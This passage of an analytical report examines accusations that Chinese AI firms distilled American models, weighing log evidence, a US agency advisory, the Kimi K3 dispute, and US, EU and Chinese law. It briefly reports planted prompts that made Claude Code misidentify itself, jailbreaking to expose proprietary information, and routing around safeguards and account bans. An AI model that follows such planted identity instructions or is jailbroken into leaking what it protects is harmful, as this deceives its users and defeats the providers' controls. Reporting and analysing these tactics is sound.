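| Means of access | False identities, stolen payment details, resold access, hidden origins | People in China who only want to use the model |
| Purpose | Accounts linked to rivals' staff; timing that fits a rival's plans; training software written with Claude | Staff who are comparing products or writing unrelated code |
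| Pattern of queries | Many similar prompts on a few subjects (Anthropic); prompts on many subjects (Google) | Benchmark groups, academics, businesses that reuse one prompt |
| Kind of output | Reasoning, and grades for other answers | Customers who check a model's working or mark essays |
| Resulting student | The names of models, such as Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 | Developers whose models improved for other reasons |

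Evidence about access can make query evidence much more useful. In the earlier example, a detector watching mixed traffic raised 59 correct flags and about 300 wrong ones. Suppose the provider then checks whether accounts in each flagged window share payment details, and finds that they do in 80% of the windows that contain copying and 2% of the others. Keeping only the windows with shared details would leave 47 correct flags and 6 wrong ones, so almost nine in ten would be right. But if many innocent people bought access through the same resellers, the 2% might really be 20%. The provider would then keep about 60 wrong flags, and fewer than half of the remaining flags would be right.

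Neither kind of evidence shows what the customer did with the answers. The best evidence of purpose in Anthropic's September report comes from customers who used Claude to carry out the distillation. According to the report, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and run and monitor the training. A customer who asks for help training a model on Claude's answers has stated the purpose, so the provider doesn't need to infer it from statistics. Anthropic also says that Zhipu's employees switched from Claude Fable to other models expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

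Other claims about purpose are much weaker. MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on it. Anthropic took the absence of MiniMax's own models as a sign that the company wanted to harvest conversations. But a reseller would naturally stock American models that its customers cannot buy directly, and a company hiding its ownership would have reason to leave out its own. Anthropic was more tentative about Xiaomi, saying only that it "may have" offered a free trial of its model to attract conversations to harvest.

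### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside the providers can repeat these analyses, because the logs are private. Anthropic says that it identified each company in February "with high confidence", but it gives no error rate for its attributions and does not say how many accounts it first suspected and later cleared. TechInformed had found no public response from any of the three companies when it published its report on the accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about the June letter. Not responding is poor evidence of guilt, since a company has little to gain by arguing about records it cannot see.

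The reports support each other to some extent. Just Security, a law and policy journal, presents OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's report as parts of one pattern, and Anthropic says that partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. If OpenAI and Anthropic identified DeepSeek independently, the case against it is considerably stronger. But Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other laboratories, and two companies using the same list of suspicious addresses will tend to agree even if the list is wrong.

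Outsiders could test some of the claims. Customers who saved Kimi's answers from the period when Moonshot was forwarding requests could compare them with answers from Claude and from the real Kimi model. Proving that Qwen learned from Claude would be harder. Anthropic's watermark cannot confirm it, because Alibaba's campaign took place before Anthropic began releasing watermarked models in August 2026.

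The companies also benefit if people believe them. They compete with the firms they accuse, some of which give away models to customers who might otherwise pay for one. The title of OpenAI's memo to lawmakers, which Mahmood cites, refers to the "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Anthropic argued in February that the attacks strengthen the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It also claimed that the accused laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

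These interests do not make the logs false, and a provider would take a risk by inventing details about staff profiles and payment methods. The interests matter more for claims the logs cannot support, because traffic can show that a company collected 13 million answers but not how much its model improved. Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, accepts that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. But she finds the size of the benefit unclear from public information and thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no figures with that claim.

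No provider has published a comparable report about an American rival, although American companies distil each other's models too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes court testimony in which OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk first answered that AI companies generally distil one another, and when pressed said, "Partly." The article also says that the open Olmo models, which its author helps build at the Allen Institute for AI, learned partly from closed ones. In the author's view, most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent.

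Some definitions exclude such cases. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised access that helps develop models for a foreign adversary or organisations under its control. By that definition, an American company could copy a competitor's model through false accounts without committing adversarial distillation.

The evidence is also easier to gather against Chinese companies. A Chinese laboratory has to disguise itself to use Claude, and the disguise leaves traces. An American start-up could open and pay for an account in its own name and collect answers for training, and Anthropic would have only the queries as evidence. Google's published case rests on queries alone, and Google did not say who sent them.

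## Government findings, company documents and the dispute over their weight

A government can use sources that a provider lacks, including intelligence about what the accused companies did with the answers. The US government published its most detailed account on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI.

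### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that these companies had taken billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report also names all of them except StepFun. Anthropic had also accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name.

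The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to companies collecting answers on an industrial scale, against the providers' terms and through resellers that hide where the requests come from. They also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But collecting many answers shows only that a company wants them, and the agencies give no measurement of how much the answers improved the companies' models.

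Most of the detail is about which American models each company used and, usually, which skills it was after. The agencies say StepFun used Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model's coding, and that MiniMax planted instructions in its prompts to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that, according to the agencies, StepFun pooled its employees' premium subscriptions and spread sessions evenly across them. A single provider would have trouble seeing that from its own traffic, so the agencies probably had other sources.

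Some of the evidence seems to come from the providers. The agencies report that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, but Anthropic had already reported this in February, so the government's finding adds little on that point.

The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns, which would be a much stronger claim.

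### Checking the lists against dates and licences

The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Several of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The table shows which of them were available by each release.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed teachers that had appeared since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
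| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never released models with those names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini or the GPT-4.1 models.

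The later versions of V3 can explain most of the list. DeepSeek could have trained V3.1 on answers from GPT-5, and V3.2 on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But neither teacher model existed in mid-2025, when the agencies say this copying ended, and neither can have contributed to any version of R1. The most likely explanation is that the agencies grouped about a year of collection, some of it later than they state, under the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models.

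For the original R1, that leaves GPT-4 and GPT-4o as possible teachers. R1's main advance was writing out long reasoning before answering, which neither of those models does. OpenAI suspected that the teacher was its reasoning model o1, which is not on the agencies' list. The advisory therefore does little to support the most famous accusation against DeepSeek, although it may well be right about later models.

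Moonshot's list has a different problem, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone download, modify and sell the model, and does not restrict use of its outputs. Moonshot could have run the model on its own machines and trained on its outputs without asking OpenAI. The agencies list it alongside Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic does not sell in China. They also count MiniMax's use of Claude Code to write its own software among its offences. That may have broken Anthropic's access rules, but using a model to write code does not in itself train a student model on its answers.

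Because of these errors, a model's presence on one of the lists is not enough to establish that a company used it without permission, or used it to train the student model named. The errors do not show that the campaigns were invented, and the providers' logs are separate evidence that they happened.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so journalists who called it the cost of the whole model had misread it. Distilled data would also have been cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4's output, so ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000. The agencies may mean what American companies spent to build the teacher models, but that is a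 separate cost, which developers do not include when they train on another model's answers.

### What the agencies advised

The agencies asked American providers to look for suspicious accounts, for instance by comparing an account's usage with what its subscription would normally support and by watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. They also asked providers to alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, and to share intelligence with other providers, cloud companies and resellers, because no single company sees the whole of a distributed campaign.

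SecureWorld reports that the agencies consider thousands to millions of queries on one topic far more than legitimate use requires. The lower end of that range is too low, because a single job on Google's approved distillation service could collect far more, and a company testing a model on its own documents could easily send several thousand.

The changes to answers that the agencies suggest are milder than the corrupted reasoning in the laboratory experiments. SecureWorld lists them as shallower reasoning, different but still correct routes to an answer, and variations in style. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies advise making these changes only when a provider judges a request malicious with high confidence, and not telling the user.

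Two of the three changes may achieve little. In Jiang's experiment, freely paraphrased answers trained a student model about as well as the originals. Shallower reasoning would probably hurt a student model more, but it would also hurt a wrongly suspected customer more. The secrecy may not last, since the agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

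As an exception, the agencies say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers. This would meet the main objection to secret alteration if providers could recognise evaluators, but Khilar's monitor flagged small groups running a mathematics benchmark about as often as it flagged distillers. Evaluators would therefore have to register with the provider first, and those who wanted to test the model as ordinary customers see it would have good reason not to.

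### The accusation about Kimi K3

The White House had been making similar accusations since the spring. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

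Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The Information reported that K3 led a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes Kratsios as saying that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models that let it switch quickly between means of access.

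Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, argued that because Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, the accusation implied that Moonshot had distilled, trained and released a leading model in 15 days, which he said would be a Guinness world record. His reply appears in *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

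Xia's starting date is wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had temporarily put export controls on Fable, and Lawfare, a legal publication, dated Fable's withdrawal to 12 June and its return to 1 July. Anyone with access to Fable before the withdrawal could have begun collecting answers more than a month before K3 appeared.

Even so, most of K3's knowledge cannot have come from Fable, because pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text, takes far longer than a month for a model of K3's size. But Kratsios said only that Moonshot had distilled Fable in developing K3, and a developer can add a teacher model's answers late in training. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and helps build the open Olmo models, doubted in *How distillation is used today* that there was time even for this. In his account, a first round of training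 on a teacher's answers is followed by a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning, so Fable probably had no impact on K3, though it could help later models.

The agencies repeated the claim in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. They and Lambert may both be right if Moonshot collected Fable's answers for K3 but had too little time to benefit much from them.

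Moonshot gave its most detailed denial a day before Kratsios's accusation, in response to rumours. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, as saying that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and that its gains came from original work on its architecture. Huang said these improvements included a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, which had the same effect as doubling the training data. According to the same report, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

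Moonshot could not have copied an optimiser from Claude's answers, because the answers contain nothing about how Anthropic adjusts parameters. If Huang's description is accurate, K3 relies substantially on Moonshot's own engineering. Moonshot could also have trained K3 on Claude's answers, and Huang denied only that K3 was a copy.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, took K3's score as a sign that Chinese laboratories might simply be good at building models. The score is weaker evidence of this than he suggests, because a student model can outperform its teacher. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to good internal distillation from Opus.

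### What Chinese researchers published

Reuters used documents that anyone can read, whereas outsiders have to trust whoever holds the logs and intelligence. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published their findings on 17 November 2026. The story appears on AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

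In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems.

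The researchers state in their papers that they collected the answers and what they did with them, so the papers are better evidence of purpose than anything in the providers' published reports except SenseTime's use of Claude to run its own distillation. But the papers are much weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because the researchers published their methods under their own names, as the Alpaca team at Stanford had done, and a set of 10,750 examples is tiny compared with the millions of exchanges that Anthropic counted. Whether the researchers broke OpenAI's terms depends on whether their student models compete with OpenAI's models, and Reuters notes that the restriction has exceptions.

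Reuters also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but its documents do not instruct companies to distil American models. These findings give some context for the agencies' remark about government awareness. Beijing plainly knows that its companies distil and promotes the practice, as Amazon and Google do when they sell distillation services, but the documents do not establish whether officials knew about false accounts.

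### China's reply and the charge of a double standard

China's commerce ministry first responded on 27 July, after the accusation about K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by a research centre at Georgetown University, its spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. The ministry pointed to the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

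China replied to the September advisory within a day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a Chinese government spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from one another, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

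The agencies agree with the ministry that the technique is neutral. They condemn the false accounts and the breach of the providers' terms, which the ministry's argument does not address. Chinese officials came closer to addressing these complaints in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments.

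The charge of a double standard deserves more attention. The clearest case of an American company learning from a Chinese model is Thinking Machines. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the company began fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, with text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had released K2.5 as an open-weight model, which Sequoia argues gave Thinking Machines a legal way to learn from it. This is accepted distillation, and the agencies were wrong to treat Moonshot's use of OpenAI's open-weight model differently.

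Elon Musk's company xAI is a closer match to the Chinese cases. Musk testified in 2026, under cross-examination in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's technology. This is better evidence than a rival's accusation, because people have little reason to make such an admission falsely. Musk later added that "it is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", as TechRound reported. This remark is a weaker admission, because validation usually means checking a model's answers against another's, which need not involve training.

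Semafor described Musk's admission as perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far and suggested that he might feel entitled to distil from a company he helped to found. A few months later, the US agencies listed xAI's model Grok among the victims of Chinese distillation and issued no comparable notice about xAI. The ministry has a point about permission, because OpenAI's terms restrict American competitors as well as Chinese ones. The cases may differ in the means of access, since nothing in the reported testimony suggests that xAI used false identities or stolen payment details.

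The other accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the documents, and its only reported denial was of a separate allegation about the supply of processors.

### How much the copying contributed

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have closed much of the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside others such as engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A developer could settle the question for its own model by training it twice, with and without the American models' answers, and comparing the results. None of the accused companies has published such a comparison, and nobody else has the material to make one.

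Benchmark scores over time are a poor substitute. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published a report in October 2026. Its web companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, plots the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

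These dates do not fit the official's explanation well. Most of the narrowing took place before 2025, but the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 and most of the named companies' copying from mid-2025 or later. The American lead grew during 2025 as the copying increased. However, earlier copying may have gone unrecorded, and the lead might have grown faster without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that convergence does not establish causation, and that benchmark data cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

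Lambert tried to estimate the benefit from the amount of text. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. The developers of Olmo 3, a good open model, fine-tuned it on about 20 billion, so the two companies could have collected many times what it needed. Lambert thought this could meaningfully improve their models.

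On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than a fifth of Olmo 3's dataset. Lambert concluded that the exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and many people have since cited the small number to dispute the claim that DeepSeek depends on copying.

That argument is much weaker now. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July 2026, which would be at least 120 billion tokens, although DeepSeek was forwarding some of its customers' requests and may not have kept all the answers. The earlier, smaller count was also never relevant to R1, because it covered only exchanges with Claude, and it was OpenAI that suspected DeepSeek of copying for R1.

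The stage of training matters as well as the amount. Lambert's mid-2026 analysis attributes most of the benefit to supervised fine-tuning, where the student learns to predict a teacher's written answers, often from about a million prompts. These answers help most when a developer enters a subject where it has little data of its own, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the student must generate its own attempts, which another model cannot supply and which take most of the computing. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the share of the final performance that comes from the teacher's answers should fall.

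Lambert was answering the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Anthropic's reports partly support Thompson, because they describe DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, and those grades can serve as rewards. Lambert replies that the samples were few, that such grading is messy, and that a model like Fable is too expensive to use this way throughout training. Builders of open models have also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one may teach better. Lambert builds such models, partly with other models' outputs, and so has a stake in the answer. But Lambert's account of the training stages matches the open projects' published methods, which other researchers can rerun.

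Lambert does see one way distillation could matter more for Chinese companies than for their American rivals. Developers use computing power to generate training data as well as to train on it, so a laboratory that buys answers from an American provider is in effect renting extra processors. Getting round a provider's ban is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. If Lambert is right, each new limit on chip sales makes American models' answers more valuable to Chinese developers. Washington announced further limits on 16 November, the day before Reuters published its investigation.

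## How contracts, statutes and bills draw the line

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of violating American providers' terms of use. Those terms are contracts, and breaking a contract is not normally a crime. Whether unauthorised distillation is also unlawful depends mostly on older rules about copyright, trade secrets and computer fraud, and on bills that were still before Congress in November 2026.

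### What the terms forbid

OpenAI and Google forbid customers to train models that compete with theirs. Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's answers without the company's approval. The table compares the 2025 versions of these rules with DeepSeek's terms and some open-weight licences.

| Terms or licence | Rule on training with the model's answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, business terms | Forbids models that compete with OpenAI's. Allows fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service, and models that classify or organise data if the customer keeps them in-house |
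| Google, Gemini API terms | Forbids models that compete with the service, and attempts to extract the model's parameters |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Forbids training any AI model without approval |
| DeepSeek, terms of use | Allows training other models, and names distillation as an example |
| Llama 3 licence, April 2024 | Forbids improving any large language model except Llama |
| Llama 3.1 licence, July 2024 | Allows it, if the name of any student the developer releases begins with "Llama" |
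| Gemma 3 terms | Allows it, but Google's limits on how people may use Gemma then apply to the student |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT licences | No restriction |

Suppose a hospital uses a provider's model to sort 5,000 letters by department, then trains a small model on the results to take over the sorting. OpenAI's terms allow this if the hospital keeps the small model in-house, while Anthropic's policy requires approval. If the hospital sold the model to other hospitals, OpenAI's exception would no longer cover it, and whether the terms allowed it would depend on whether a letter sorter competes with OpenAI. That is unclear, because a general-purpose chatbot can also sort letters.

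Meta changed its licence between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 to let developers train rival models on Llama's answers. A developer who did this with Llama 3 in May 2024 broke the licence, but one who ran identical code with Llama 3.1 that August did not, provided the new model's name met the licence's requirements.

### Whether a court would enforce them

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. When they wrote, providers had suspended accounts for breaking the terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

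Their main reason is that a provider probably does not own the answers it is trying to control. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and a chatbot's answers usually have none. Several providers also give the customer any rights they hold in the answers, then forbid the customer to use those answers to compete. Henderson and Lemley compare such a provider to a dictionary publisher that tries to control how readers use the words they learned from it.

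Without copyright, a provider must rely mainly on contract law, which is state law. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when this applies to contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on a disc under a licence that banned commercial use. Nobody owned copyright in the listings, but an appeals court enforced the licence because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a website that transcribed song lyrics it did not own accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. A different appeals court rejected the claim as equivalent to a copyright claim.

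OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all choose California law in their terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that X, formerly Twitter, could not use its terms to stop a company from copying and selling posts that belonged to X's users. AI providers are in a somewhat stronger position because they pay to generate the answers, while X's users wrote the posts without pay.

Contracts also cannot bind people who never accepted them. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and Gudibande and colleagues collected conversations that ChatGPT users had published. A provider might have a claim against whoever first passed the answers on, but a much weaker one against whoever trained on them.

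Damages would be hard to prove even against a customer who had accepted the terms. The customer would already have paid for the answers, so the provider would have to show that it lost further sales because of the student model.

Providers have a good reply to the copyright argument. A ban on training is much narrower than copyright, because the customer may still copy, publish and sell the answers. A provider can therefore say that it is selling a service on a condition, as ProCD did, and not claiming to own the text. It can also close an account without going to court, which makes the terms a dependable basis for refusing service, though they remain a doubtful basis for collecting money.

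Henderson and Lemley accept that weak terms leave providers with fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse. They would still prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to restrict, because private terms can discourage honest research and limit competition.

### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

Officials and providers often call distillation theft. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks what property the distiller would have stolen. Copyright may protect a model's software, but training a student on the model's answers does not copy any software. Nor does training on answers by itself use a patented method, and the leading laboratories have not claimed that it does.

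Trade-secret law is a better fit. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids people to acquire the information by "improper means", which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. Opening accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. It is harder to say which secret the copier acquired, because the provider shows its model's answers to any customer who asks.

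The closest case is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance premiums and let the public look up individual quotes for free. Its competitors hired a hacker, whose program collected more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that although no single quote was secret, taking enough of them could amount to taking the database. In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated Compulife's trade secrets.

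A provider could argue that millions of answers add up to its model in the same way. Sokhansanj thinks *Compulife* does not extend that far, partly because it concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Another difference is that the 43 million quotes were part of the database itself, whereas a model's answers are not part of its parameters. The attack by Carlini and colleagues on a model's last layer is closer to *Compulife*, because it recovers parameters that the provider keeps secret. A customer who did this under their own name could call it reverse engineering, but sending the same queries under a false name might make it misappropriation.

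Hidden reasoning may also qualify, since a provider that shows only a summary is trying to keep the rest secret. Sokhansanj agrees that the case would be different if copiers obtained full private reasoning, but in July 2026 saw no evidence that they had. The September advisory lists extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics, but it is unclear how much of it any copier has obtained.

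A court might have answered part of this question in a recent suit. The plaintiff claimed that the defendant had stolen trade secrets by jailbreaking a model, which means using prompts that get it to ignore its restrictions. According to Sokhansanj, observers found the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a judge ruled on it.

Some people want to bring distillation under the federal laws on economic espionage and foreign theft of trade secrets, which provide for criminal penalties and sanctions. Sokhansanj warns that a definition written for Chinese companies would spread to private lawsuits, where American providers could use it against American rivals and open models. Those providers would then gain a property right in their models' answers without Congress having debated it.

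### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. The Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the offence depends on whether a person may enter a part of the system, not on why they enter it.

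A customer who opens an account in their own name and secretly trains a rival model is in much the same position as Van Buren, because they have an improper purpose but the provider gave them access. Sokhansanj therefore thinks that breaking the provider's terms is generally not enough for liability.

The law treats access differently once a provider has shut someone out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook told Power Ventures to stop collecting data and blocked its IP addresses. Power Ventures switched to new addresses, and an appeals court held that its access after the warning was unauthorised. Sokhansanj cites a newer case, *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the defendants typed other people's credentials into a public state website to reach protected records. An appeals court upheld their convictions.

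The advisory describes conduct much like Power Ventures'. When a provider blocks one route, the Chinese companies' software automatically sends requests through another. A company that does this can hardly argue that it thought it still had permission. False identities and resold accounts, of the kind that Anthropic reported, could also support a case. But the comparison with *Cuomo* is imperfect, because the defendants there obtained other people's records, while a distiller obtains newly written answers to its own questions.

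Even a successful prosecution would do little to settle whether distillation itself is illegal. A person who returned under a false name after a ban and used Claude only to write poetry could have committed the same offence as someone who trained a student model on its answers.

### The European Union and China

European copyright law also requires human creativity, so it usually won't protect a chatbot's answers. The EU has a separate right that protects databases, but in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) its Court of Justice limited this right to databases whose makers invested in gathering or checking existing material. A provider creates its answers, so the right probably doesn't cover them.

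But European courts may enforce the terms more readily than American ones. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site collected flight data from Ryanair's website against the airline's conditions. EU law prevents the owner of a protected database from using a contract to remove certain rights of its users. The EU's Court of Justice held that these limits do not apply to an unprotected database, so Ryanair could restrict the use of its data by contract, subject to national law. The lack of copyright in a model's answers may likewise leave a provider freer to restrict their use by contract in Europe, whereas in the United States it may defeat the contract.

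The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to study and test a product lawfully in their possession, unless they are under a valid duty not to. A clause against reverse engineering could therefore matter more than it does under the American statute. The EU's rules on computer crime, however, are close to *Van Buren*. Member states must punish access that infringes a security measure, but a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution.

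In 2025 China added a provision to its Anti-Unfair Competition Law that forbids businesses to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. A provider could argue that this covers a Chinese company that collects answers through false accounts, though a court would have to decide whether answers generated on request count as data that the provider "holds". The provision does not mention distillation, and training on answers obtained openly would not seem to break it.

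### The White House memorandum

As Sokhansanj quotes it, the April memorandum from Michael Kratsios, known as NSTM-4, calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models and keeping the market competitive, but condemns "deliberate", "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the memorandum says that these campaigns use jailbreaking to expose proprietary information and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection.

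These criteria are narrower than the providers' terms. An academic who trained a small model on 5,000 answers collected under their own name might break Anthropic's policy without running the kind of campaign Kratsios describes.

The memorandum creates no offence and sets no penalty. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it promises that the government will share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) called for specific accountability measures and for rules that address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

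### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill with much sharper consequences in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

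- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Because one condition is enough, a breach of terms can make someone an attacker even if they used their real name and did not break into any system. The third condition, breach of terms, therefore lets each provider decide part of what counts as an attack. For example, training a non-competing model on Claude's answers without approval would meet it, while training the same model on ChatGPT's answers might not. Henderson and Lemley wanted legislators to separate good uses from bad, but this part of the bill would adopt the providers' private rules and back them with federal sanctions.

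The bill sets no minimum scale, so a few hundred queries could qualify. The student's quality and its resemblance to the teacher are also irrelevant, so an investigator would not need a provenance test. Purpose does matter, and officials may infer it from the volume, pattern and timing of queries, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic reported these signs in February, but innocent evaluators can show some of them too.

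Under the bill, training that complies with the terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, is not an attack. Training on an open-weight model is not an attack either, because the bill protects only closed models. Moonshot's use of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b, which the agencies listed in September among Moonshot's offences, would fall outside the bill's definition.

The consequences fall only on foreigners. An "entity of concern" includes any foreign person or organisation that is based in China or Russia, is controlled by a company based there, or carries out an extraction attack. A French start-up could therefore qualify by carrying out an attack, while an American start-up that did the same could not.

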